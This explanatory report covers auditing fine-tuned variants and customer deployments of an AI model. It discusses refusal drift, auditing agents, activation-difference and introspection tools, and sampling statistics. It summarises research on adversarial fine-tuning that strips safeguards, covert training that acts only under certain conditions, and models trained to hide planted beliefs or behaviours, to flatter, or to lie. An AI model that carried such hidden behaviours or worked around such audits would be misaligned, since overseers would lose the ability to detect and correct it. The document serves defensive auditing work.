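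Changes of character appear to be worse in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the damage from fine-tuning on insecure code, and 0.90 for reckless medical advice. They saw the effect consistently only in models above 200 billion parameters. A reassuring result on an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore almost no evidence about a frontier one. However, the correlations are based on 13 models and an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

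For refusals, the trend is less clear. Hawkins and colleagues found smaller changes in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters than in those of around 1 billion, but the fourfold rise in Portuguese occurred in one of the larger models. Frontier models usually refuse more reliably to begin with, so fine-tuning may weaken their refusals more. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, though they say this could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. A closed provider can also screen customers' training data and filter the variant's output, which would reduce the harm without changing what happens to the weights.

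An auditor can safely conclude from this research that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals, sometimes strengthens them and sometimes has no effect, and that the parent model's refusal rate doesn't predict which. The percentages apply only to the models tested. If the provider wants an estimate for its 280 variants before anyone has tested them, it could fine-tune the parent model on a few typical datasets, such as claims letters, medical notes and program code, and publish the range of results.

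## Auditing a single fine-tuned variant

An insurer that wants to rely on its claims model needs an audit of that model, because an estimate of likely drift is not enough. The auditor obtains the parent model, the variant, and the training data and settings. The auditor reviews the data first to see which extra tests are worth running, then runs the same tests on both models and examines the differences. After running the extra tests, the auditor decides which of the parent's findings still hold for the variant.

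### Obtaining the data, the settings and both models

The auditor should ask for the complete training file, since a customer's summary will describe only what the customer meant to teach the model. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the auditor needs the scoring code as well as the prompts. With the training settings, including the learning rate, number of passes, batch size, adapter strength and random seed, the auditor can repeat the job and see how much the results vary between runs. Saved intermediate versions are also useful in case the final one fails.

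The parent used for comparison has to be the exact version that was audited. Suppose a customer has trained its model in five rounds, and each round made it comply with one more harmful request in every hundred. An auditor who compared each version only with the one before would see changes small enough to ignore, even though the final version complies with five more harmful requests in every hundred than the audited parent.

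The auditor also has to check that the files belong together. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can record a hash of the training file when the job starts, and the auditor can compare it with the hash of the file they received. If the parent model's weights are published, the auditor can download them, but has to rely on the customer for the variant and the data.

### Reviewing the training data

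Software can count the examples, languages, duplicates and refusals in the training file, and a content filter can flag openly harmful text. The auditor then reads a random sample. If 1% of the examples are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 0.1% are bad, the auditor needs about 3,000 for the same chance. An AI model can summarise the rest in batches.

Some bad examples are about ordinary subjects. Some of the insurer's old letters, for instance, might understate what it owes policyholders. They would contain nothing for a content filter to flag, but a model trained on them could learn to mislead people about money.

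A clean result from a training-data filter is weak evidence, even for ruling out deliberate misuse. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight harmful training sets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one set, harmful examples made up 1% of otherwise ordinary data, and the tool flagged only ordinary examples. Data can also look more harmful than it is. One of the study's benign sets was insecure code written for teaching, and training on such code does not cause emergent misalignment.

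### Running the same tests on parent and variant

The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound similar, difficult tasks and neutral questions that might reveal a change of character. The original model and the fine-tuned variant get the same system prompt, temperature and scoring method. It helps to test first with the filters off, to see how the fine-tuning changed the model, and then with them on, to see what users will get.

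Many auditors would set a pass mark, for example that a model must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests. The parent in the specimen scope statement refused 970 of 1,000. Suppose the insurer's variant refuses 955 of the same requests and passes. Matching the answers request by request gives more detail:

| | Variant refuses | Variant complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent refuses** | 950 | 20 |
| **Parent complies** | 5 | 25 |

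The two scores differ by 1.5 percentage points. If the auditor treats them as independent samples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The paired comparison uses only the 25 requests on which the models' results differ. If training had made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about four times in 1,000.

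The margin of error shrinks as well. If the variant is worse on b requests and better on c, out of n in total, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 20, c = 5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 1.0 point. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 2,900 requests per model to get the same margin. Pairing helps because some requests are easy for both models to refuse and others are hard for both, and comparing the two models' answers to each request removes that variation.

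Some disagreements are random, and the auditor can estimate how many by running the parent model twice. Random changes should go about equally in both directions, so they would not explain a 20 to 5 split. Scoring mistakes are harder to rule out, but the auditor can check the 25 disagreements by hand, which is much easier than checking 1,000 answers.

The pass mark is still useful alongside the comparison. If the parent handles some kind of request badly, a variant that behaves identically will handle it badly too.

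### Examining the differences and probing further

Suppose 14 of the 20 new failures involve requests for help with insurance fraud, and the test set contained only 40 such requests. Then the variant has started to comply with more than a third of them, which its overall refusal rate of 95.5% does not show.

Fixed tests find only the changes that their designers expected. To look for unexpected changes, the auditor can give both models a wide range of ordinary prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a method that analyses the models' internal features, and tended to describe differences more generally.

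Once the auditor has found a change in behaviour, the training data may help to explain it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a way to search for the examples responsible. The researchers run the old and new answers through the original model and use the difference in its internal activity to characterise the change. They developed the method for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it may need adapting for a file of claims letters.

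The auditor then writes new tests based on the training data, using its language, format, subject and any system prompt that recurs in it. On a standard set of harmful questions, the harmful models in Egler and colleagues' study looked fairly safe. For some, the full extent of the harm was visible only when the questions resembled the training data. For the insurer's variant, the auditor could invent policyholders with clear entitlements and check whether the letters state the right sums. The auditor should also run every new test on the parent, because otherwise they can't tell whether training caused a failure.

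### Deciding

The auditor should set the largest acceptable change before seeing any results. Suppose the limit is a rise of two percentage points in compliance with harmful requests. In the example, the rise is probably between 0.5 and 2.5 points. The variant has become worse, but the auditor can't yet say whether the rise is within the limit, and should run more requests.

The auditor has to decide on each finding separately. After a new test, the auditor might keep the parent's limit on dangerous capability for the insurer's variant, but report a separate refusal rate and add a warning about fraud. If the variant fails, the customer could return to an intermediate version, retrain the model or accept a filter that covers the problem. After any retraining, the auditor has to repeat the comparison, even if the data is unchanged.

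### An AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

A human team would need a long time to do all this for 280 variants. Egler and colleagues tested whether an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could do it. They gave the agent access to the training data, the parent and the variant, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10.

The agent had up to six tools. These let it read individual training examples, get a summary of the whole file, question both models, run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, rewrite that benchmark to match the training data, and write and run its own code.

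The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service to produce eight harmful variants and five benign ones. The harmful variants reproduced published methods of removing safeguards or giving a model a harmful character, some of which changed its behaviour only under particular conditions. The benign variants were trained separately on Alpaca, questions about proteins and disease, helpful answers, text in Kashmiri, and the insecure code for teaching.

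For each set of tools, the agent audited every variant 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful variants and 100 of benign ones. The researchers then chose a threshold score that would produce a given rate of false alarms. The table shows the share of audits of harmful variants that scored at or above that threshold.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
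| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading examples and questioning models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with the tailored benchmark and data summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, with code but without the standard benchmark | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

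The agent's best detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate was 56.2%, and at that setting it caught each of the eight harmful variants at least once. Extra tools did not always help. With no false alarms allowed, the agent's detection rate was 6.2% with the largest set of tools and 45.3% with a smaller set.

The larger set did badly because one harmless model received an unusually high score. At a threshold of 9, about 90 of the 160 harmful audits (56.2%) were flagged, along with one of the 100 benign audits, a false-alarm rate of 1%. To exclude that benign audit, the researchers had to raise the threshold to 10, which only about ten of the harmful audits (6.2%) reached.

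Extra tools can also distract an agent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of tools for an agent auditing 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. The agent had neither the training data nor the parent model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Nine of the 12 extra tools made it do worse on the hardest group of models.

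Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often neglected a useful tool, followed false leads from a noisy one, or saw the right evidence without working out what it meant. Agents that read summaries from another auditing program questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. An auditor should therefore test a set of tools on variants with known faults, and on harmless ones, before using it on a customer's model.

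### Harmless training with harmful effects

The agent in Egler and colleagues' study often gave benign variants high scores, sometimes with good reason. The Kashmiri variant occasionally answered harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. But with the protein variant, the agent mistook the data for false medical information.

The study counts both as false alarms because its aim is to detect tampering. An auditor of the hypothetical provider also wants to know whether the variant is less safe than its parent, and for that purpose the Kashmiri result is a real finding. A single risk score mixes these two questions. It would be clearer to have the agent judge only the intent behind the training data and to use the paired tests to measure the change in safety.

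Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers from a benign model. Agents more capable than Claude Sonnet 4 are now available, and they might catch more harmful variants but also find more faults in benign ones. Anyone using a newer agent would therefore have to measure the detection and false-positive rates again rather than rely on the published ones.

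Repeating the audit seems to help. In one version, ten agents audited the same variant, and another agent read their reports and investigated further. Using only the training data and access to both models, the agents together detected 49.4% of harmful variants without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Ten audits of each of the 280 variants would cost at least $2,800, far less than a human audit.

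### How many alarms would be real

Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, many alarms will be false if harmful variants are rare. Suppose 3 of the hypothetical provider's 280 fine-tuned variants are harmful, and the agent performs as well as in its best result:

- Harmful variants caught: 3 × 0.562 = 1.7
- False alarms: 277 × 0.01 = 2.8

The provider would get four or five alarms, and a little over a third of them would be real. Harmful variants might be rarer at a larger provider.

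| | 280 variants | 10,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful variants | 3 | 10 |
| Caught | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Missed | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| False alarms | 2.8 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 38% | 5% |

In the second case, only about one alarm in 19 is real. A provider that automatically shut down every variant with an alarm would cut off 100 innocent customers to stop five or six harmful ones. It makes more sense to treat an alarm as a reason for a person to investigate. A small team can examine every alarm if there are four or five, but with more than 100 the provider would need a second round of screening.

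The absence of an alarm is also only limited evidence that a variant is safe. Each of the 280 variants has a 1.1% chance of being harmful before it is audited, and still has a chance of about 0.5% if the audit raises no alarm.

The 1% false alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on 100 audits of five benign models. If the audits had been independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5.4%. At 5.4%, the provider would get about 15 false alarms from its 277 harmless variants. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests because the agent audited each model 20 times, so the audits were not independent. A sixth harmless model with unusual data might have raised an alarm nearly every time. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new ones. A provider could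 get a better estimate by running the agent on a few hundred of its own variants and having people check a random sample, including some without alarms.

### Comparing the models' internals

As a model processes text, each of its layers calculates a long list of numbers, known as activations. An auditor with access to both the original model and the fine-tuned variant can give them the same text and compare their activations. The differences may show what the variant learned, even if the auditor has never seen its training data.

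Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in four steps:

1. They gave the parent and the variant 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the customer's subject.
2. At a middle layer, they subtracted the parent's activations from the variant's for each of the first five tokens, and averaged the results over all the samples.
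3. They converted the average difference into a list of related words.
4. They added an enlarged copy of the difference to the variant's activations while it answered everyday prompts, which exaggerated whatever it had learned.

One model had been trained on risky financial advice. When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about making money from high-growth stocks.

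The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to both models. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. Agents that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more precise descriptions, the success rates were 30% and 1%.

These 33 models were unusually easy cases. Each had trained on examples with something in common, such as a single invented fact, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to that shared element. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The insurer's letters all concern claims, so training on them might leave a readable trace, though mixing in general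 conversations could hide it.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works better with mixed data. The method compares only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. At each position in ordinary text, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most in the variant, then identifies the tokens that appear most often across positions. It outperformed Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text.

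Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a model whose creators had planted 52 beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer and trained it to hide them. The results pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, the word "chocolate" ranked high because one planted belief was that scoring systems favour recipes containing chocolate. But the researchers could compare the words with a list of the planted beliefs, and an auditor without such a list might not know why "chocolate" ranked high.

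The method needs each model's scores for its whole vocabulary, so the provider would have to supply them or run the comparison itself.

Another approach is to have the variant describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of a parent model one known behaviour each, then trained a single adapter that makes each copy report its behaviour. The auditor attaches this adapter to a new variant and asks whether it does anything unusual. On the AuditBench models, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for one of their tools, so the advantage may be very small.

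Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine variants with covert harmful training. With five guesses allowed, the method identified the problem in 57.8% of attempts. Preparing the adapter is expensive, but the provider could then use it on all 280 variants of the same parent. The method's main weakness is a high rate of false reports. Even when the researchers attached the adapter to the unchanged parent, the parent often described behaviours from the adapter's training set. An auditor should therefore question the parent in the same way and give little weight to anything both models report.

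Researchers have developed several other tools for the same purpose:

- Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained a separate network to find the internal features that differ between parent and variant. They tested it on ten narrowly trained models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and could reduce the new behaviour by acting on those features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some differences found in this way can come from how the comparison network was trained.
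- *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Given the difference between a parent and a variant, it could tell that the variant had trained on risky financial advice. But Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that such a model can become blind to a concept that was constantly present in its own training.

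All of these methods detect what a variant learned, whether or not it is harmful. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore trained a control for each of their deliberately compromised models, using the same prompts with normal answers. Two of their results looked like successful detections until they checked them against the controls. The paper compared weights, activations and outputs, and no single method worked in every case. An auditor could make a similar control for the insurer's variant by training the parent on harmless claims letters. Any difference from the parent that also appears in the control probably comes from learning to write claims letters.

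For now, auditors can reasonably use these comparisons to suggest further tests. If "refund" and "deny" rank high for the insurer's variant, the auditor can ask it about refunds and see whether it treats policyholders fairly. The auditor would then base the conclusion on those tests. The published experiments mostly involved open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so their success rates may not apply to a frontier model.

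### When the customer withholds its data

A customer may have good reasons to keep its training data private, as with the insurer's letters, which contain names, illnesses and bank details. Without the data, the auditor can still run the paired tests and compare the models' internals, but will find it harder to know what to look for. In Egler and colleagues' study, an agent that could only question the two models detected 1.4% of harmful variants at a 1% false-alarm rate.

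If the customer won't hand over the file, it might agree to a more limited arrangement. If it trained the variant on the provider's service, the provider may still have a copy of the file. The provider could run the auditor's software on that copy and return only counts, summaries and examples without personal details. The customer could also let the auditor read the letters at the customer's offices. If it refuses both, it can disclose the settings, the languages, the number of examples and the purpose of the training. The auditor can use these to train a control on similar public data, then ask the customer to explain any large difference between the control and the variant.

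| What the auditor can use | What is possible | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data, settings and both sets of weights | The whole procedure | Harm that neither the data nor the tests bring to light |
| Both sets of weights, without the data | Paired tests, comparison of internals, introspection adapters | Behaviour that appears only in situations the data would have suggested |
| Next-token scores from both models | Paired tests and Diff Mining | The same, along with anything visible only in activations |
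| Ordinary access to both models | Paired tests and a comparison of answers | Most harm that standard questions do not trigger |
| Ordinary access to the variant only | A pass mark | Whether fine-tuning caused any of the failures |

An auditor who never saw the training data should state that beside the result in the scope statement. For the insurer's variant, the statement could read: "The variant complied with 15 more of our 1,000 harmful requests than its parent. The customer did not let us see its training data, so we could not design tests around it."

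## Choosing which deployments to test when there are thousands

The insurer's variant is one of 2,000 deployments, and no auditor has time to examine all the others as thoroughly. The auditor could pick deployments at random, sort them by risk and pick from each group, or build and test the most dangerous version that the provider's options allow. Random picks show how common a fault is among existing deployments, while a worst-case test shows how much harm the options permit, whether or not any customer has used them that way.

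Before picking deployments, the auditor has to define what counts as a failure, for example complying with more than 5% of a set of harmful requests. Each kind of failure needs its own definition and count, because a deployment can refuse harmful requests reliably and still leak customers' data.

### A random sample

An auditor who tests 59 randomly chosen deployments and sees them all pass can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of deployments would fail. If 5% would fail, each random pick would have a 95% chance of passing, and the chance of all 59 passing would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. That chance would be even lower if more than 5% would fail.

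Financial auditors use almost the same number. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2315*, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true error rate above 5% is acceptably low.

Five per cent of 2,000 is 100 deployments. The exact limit is slightly lower, because the auditor never picks the same deployment twice. If d of N deployments would fail, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

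C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 2,000 and n = 59, the result first drops below 5% when d reaches 98. As many as 97 deployments could therefore be failing even though the auditor found nothing wrong.

The total number of deployments hardly affects the percentage. A sample of 59 would support nearly the same statement about 200,000 deployments, but almost 10,000 of them could be failing.

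A single failure weakens the result considerably. If 58 deployments pass and one fails, up to 154 of the 2,000 could be failing. To keep the limit at 5% with one failure, the auditor would have needed about 93 tests. The PCAOB also expects auditors to look into the cause of an error. If the failed deployment uses a prompt template that 300 other customers copied, their deployments may have the same fault, which the auditor couldn't learn from the percentage alone.

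The worst problem with randomly sampling the hypothetical provider's deployments is that the sample will probably miss the most dangerous ones. A sample of 59 has about a 55% chance of including none of the 20 deployments with relaxed safeguards. The auditor would need to sample 277 deployments for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20, and 1,995 for a 95% chance of including them all.

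To learn about users as well as deployments, the auditor can pick deployments in proportion to their traffic, so one with twice as many requests is twice as likely to be picked. If 59 picks all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of requests go to deployments that would fail. The provider probably has the traffic figures for billing, even if it doesn't store the requests.

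### Dividing deployments by risk

The PCAOB has auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. They can sort the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group. The EU has a comparable rule for audits of very large online platforms, whose services differ from user to user. Under that rule, an auditor should, for example, sample the "cohorts or partitions" that personalisation creates, or else state the margin of error and justify it. The rule doesn't cover audits of AI models, but customised deployments present a similar problem.

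For the hypothetical provider, the auditor could test all 20 deployments with relaxed safeguards, 59 of the 280 fine-tuned variants and 59 of the 1,700 with new prompts and tools. If all 138 pass, and the test never misses a fault, the results support these statements:

| Group | Tested | How many could still be failing, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with relaxed safeguards | 20 | None |
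| 280 fine-tuned | 59 | Up to 12 (4.3%) |
| 1,700 with new prompts and tools | 59 | Up to 82 (4.8%) |

Each of the last two statements has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both are true is about 90%. Testing 72 deployments from each of these groups, for a total of 164 tests, would raise it to 95%.

Sorting by risk has a cost, which shows up when the same number of tests is spread at random over all 2,000 deployments:

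| Tests, all passed | How many of the 2,000 could still be failing | Chance of testing none of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 at random | 97 | 55% |
| 138 at random | 41 | 24% |
| All 20, and 59 from each other group | 82 | 0% |

The 138 random tests give a limit half as high for the provider as a whole. But they would include only about 19 of the 280 fine-tuned variants, so around 40 of those variants could be failing, compared with 12 under the grouped design. The random sample is better for someone who wants to know how reliable the provider's deployments are overall, while the grouped one is more useful to someone worried about the insurer's variant or the security firms.

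The provider's three categories may also be too broad. The 1,700 deployments with new prompts and tools include both a quiz game with no tools and an agent that can run code on a company's servers. The auditor could create separate groups for deployments that can execute code, move money or advise patients, and test every deployment in a group that is small and dangerous enough. Each additional large group needs about 59 more tests if the auditor wants a separate 5% limit for it, so a dozen such groups would need about 700.

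Grouping also relies on accurate records. If the provider's database lists a deployment as having no tools when the customer has since connected it to a payment system, the auditor will put it in the wrong group. The random picks from the low-risk groups help catch such errors. If several of them are more powerful than the records suggest, the auditor should sort the deployments again before drawing any conclusion.

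### Rare faults

A sample of 59 deployments from the group of 1,700 cannot rule out a rare fault. The table shows the chance that such a sample includes at least one faulty deployment, and how many deployments the auditor would need to pick to raise that chance to 95%.

| Faulty deployments among the 1,700 | Chance that 59 picks include one | Picks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 85 (5%) | 95% | 58 |
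| 17 (1%) | 45% | 274 |
| 5 (0.3%) | 16% | 766 |
| 1 (0.06%) | 3.5% | 1,615 |

An auditor has to test nearly all the deployments to be fairly sure of finding a single bad one. Whether this matters depends on the harm. The provider can wait for a complaint if one help desk in 1,700 gives rude answers. But a 5% limit is not enough if one deployment in 1,700 helps its users break into hospital networks. In that case, the auditor should look for a feature that would identify the deployment, such as access to hacking tools, and test every deployment that has it.

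### When the test itself makes mistakes

These figures all assume that the test catches every faulty deployment the auditor picks. Veterinary scientists have studied what happens when a test misses cases, because they often have to decide from a sample whether a herd is free of disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, certainty would require a perfect test on every animal, and no perfect test exists.

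If a test catches only a share s of faulty deployments, the limit after a clean sample is roughly the original limit divided by s.

| Share of faulty deployments the test catches | Limit after 59 passes | Tests needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 80% | 6.2% | 74 |
| 56% | 8.8% | 106 |
| 20% | 24.8% | 299 |

The third row matches the best detection rate of the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues built. If the auditor used that agent on 59 of the 280 fine-tuned variants and got no alarms, up to 23 of the 280 could be harmful, compared with 12 if the test caught every fault. Even testing every deployment in a group can miss faults. If the test catches 56% of faults, all 20 of the relaxed deployments could pass while three were faulty. If it catches 80%, they could all pass while one was faulty.

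Repeating a weak test helps only if its mistakes are partly random. An agent that misses a fault because nobody gave it questions in Portuguese will miss it every time. For a group as small as the 20, the auditor would do better to use two different kinds of test than to repeat one.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an auditor who tests 59 sound deployments has a 45% chance of at least one alarm, so a rule that requires 59 clean results would often reject a provider with no faults. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that allows a set number of positive results. If the auditor's test catches 80% of faulty deployments and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, the auditor could test 155 deployments, accept up to three alarms, and still keep the limit at 5%. A provider without faults would then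 fail only about 7% of the time. Allowing some positives makes sense for cattle, where a second test may be slow or expensive, but an AI auditor can usually investigate each alarm by hand and count only the real failures.

### Testing the worst case that the options allow

Sampling covers only deployments that exist when the sample is drawn. If the auditor instead tests the most dangerous version a customer could make, and it stays below a limit, the finding also covers customers who sign up later.

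OpenAI used this approach before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers releasing open weights had typically reported refusal rates for the released version, which show little about what a determined attacker could turn the model into. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured how dangerous it became.

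The researchers compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

- In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.
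- In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on tests of individual skills. In simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed an attack without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability beyond what open models already offered, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

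The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This would make gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. The researchers also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

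### When a worst-case result covers every variant

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend worst-case tests for all frontier models with published weights. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. Under the framework, developers should consider the whole range of versions that others might make and assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights allow. Even a dangerous version that takes great skill to make can spread widely, because one expert team can publish it for ordinary users to download.

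They describe the results of such tests as upper bounds, which is too strong if taken literally, because a better team may get more out of the model. A result works as an upper bound for all the variants only under certain conditions:

- The auditor tried at least as hard as any customer could, with data, tools and computing power at least as good.
- The provider's options stay the same.
- The finding concerns something that has a maximum, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

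OpenAI could make a good case for the first condition. The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, and they used OpenAI's own training technology. But they acknowledged that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple. Methods have also improved since August 2025, so someone working on the same weights today might get further.

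The second condition is easier to meet for a provider that keeps its weights private. The hypothetical provider decides how many examples customers can train on, which tools they can connect and which filters they can remove. The auditor can test the least restricted configuration with the most aggressive fine-tuning that the service permits, and the finding then holds until the provider adds an option. No such list of options exists for published weights. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected components after any material change in training data, training methods, model architecture, tools or the form of release.

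The third condition excludes many of the faults that customers care about. An auditor who has made a model as good as possible at biology has learned nothing about whether the insurer's variant understates what policyholders are owed. Nobody trained the variant to do that, and the fault isn't an extreme version of anything the auditor tested. Refusals do have a worst case, but it is uninformative for models with published weights, because an attacker can remove nearly all of the refusals. The auditor has to sample the variants to find out how often customers' own training has weakened refusals.

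A bad worst-case result is also hard to interpret. It shows that the options permit a dangerous deployment, but no customer may have built one. The provider can narrow the options and ask for a new test, or the auditor can search existing deployments for any close to the dangerous set-up.

In the example, a sensible plan would combine the methods. The auditor would use a worst-case test for dangerous capabilities, because a single bad deployment could be catastrophic. They would also examine all 20 relaxed deployments and sample the other two groups to estimate how common faults such as weak refusals are.

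### Many shallow tests or a few deep ones

An auditor with a fixed budget also has to decide how deeply to examine each deployment. Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks as auditors, with a similar trade-off between access to a model's internals, number of queries and network size.

| Task | Models audited | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | For larger auditing networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1; deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
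| Detect whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | With only the model's final answers, the auditor did no better than guessing, however many queries it made |
| Detect whether a language model is lying | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer with 100 transcripts scored 0.92; 3,000 transcripts without such access scored 0.90 |

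In the last row, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect lie detector would score 1. The score rose to 0.98 with one internal layer and 3,000 transcripts. Deeper layers barely raised the average score, although they helped with one of the four models.

These results suggest that if the provider refuses access to the model's internals, the auditor could ask for more queries instead. More queries are a reasonable substitute when estimating a refusal rate, which is an average over many answers, but would be a poor one if the auditor suspected the provider of passing off one model's answers as another's.

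In the lie-detection experiment, auditing networks with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on average on other kinds. For one kind of lie, two of the models' results fell to about the level of guessing, and more training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies worse. An auditor who finds that a test catches 80% of known faults may therefore greatly overestimate the share it would catch in customers' deployments, in which case any limit calculated from that figure will be too low.

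The first two tasks used artificial data and tiny models with five inputs each, and the third used transcripts from a benchmark. Many of the charts show the best of 64 runs, while a real auditor usually gets one. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks aren't representative of audits in general.

### Obstacles to drawing the sample

The calculations assume that the auditor has a complete list of deployments and can test any of them, and that no deployment changes between selection and testing. Any of these assumptions may fail for AI models.

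The provider can list its 280 fine-tuning jobs and the 20 customers it has exempted from safeguards, but it may know the other 1,700 only as customer accounts. One account might cover a dozen products with different prompts. An auditor who samples from an incomplete list can't find what the list leaves out. Financial auditors deal with this by sampling from another source. To find unrecorded sales, the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents. An AI auditor could start from billing records, access keys or products advertised as using the model, and check whether the deployment behind each one is on the provider's list.

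Nobody has a complete list of the variants of a model whose weights have been published. Tse and colleagues note that once people have downloaded a model, its developer has no central way to see how they change it or share it. An auditor can sample the variants on public hosting sites, but this provides no evidence about variants that people keep on their own machines. A worst-case test may be the only method that covers these private variants, subject to the conditions above.

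Even with a good list of deployments, a customer may refuse to let an auditor see its prompts or records because they are confidential. The EU's rules for online platforms (on EUR-Lex) require the platform to give its auditor all necessary data, including personal data. The hypothetical provider's auditor has no such right unless the contracts include one.

Replacing a customer that refuses with one that agrees could bias the sample, because customers with something to hide may be more likely to refuse. When auditors test a company's controls under PCAOB standards, they ordinarily count an item they can't examine as an error. If five of 59 customers refused and the auditor counted all five as failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 5% to about 17%. The provider would then have a strong reason to write audit access into its contracts.

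Missing data makes it harder to sort deployments by risk. If the provider keeps no record of prompts or tools, the auditor can't tell a quiz game from a medical adviser. The auditor can sort by what the provider has, such as filter settings, traffic and the customer's industry, and ask the provider to save each deployment's configuration from an agreed date. Until enough records exist, taking a larger random sample is safer than grouping deployments by guesswork.

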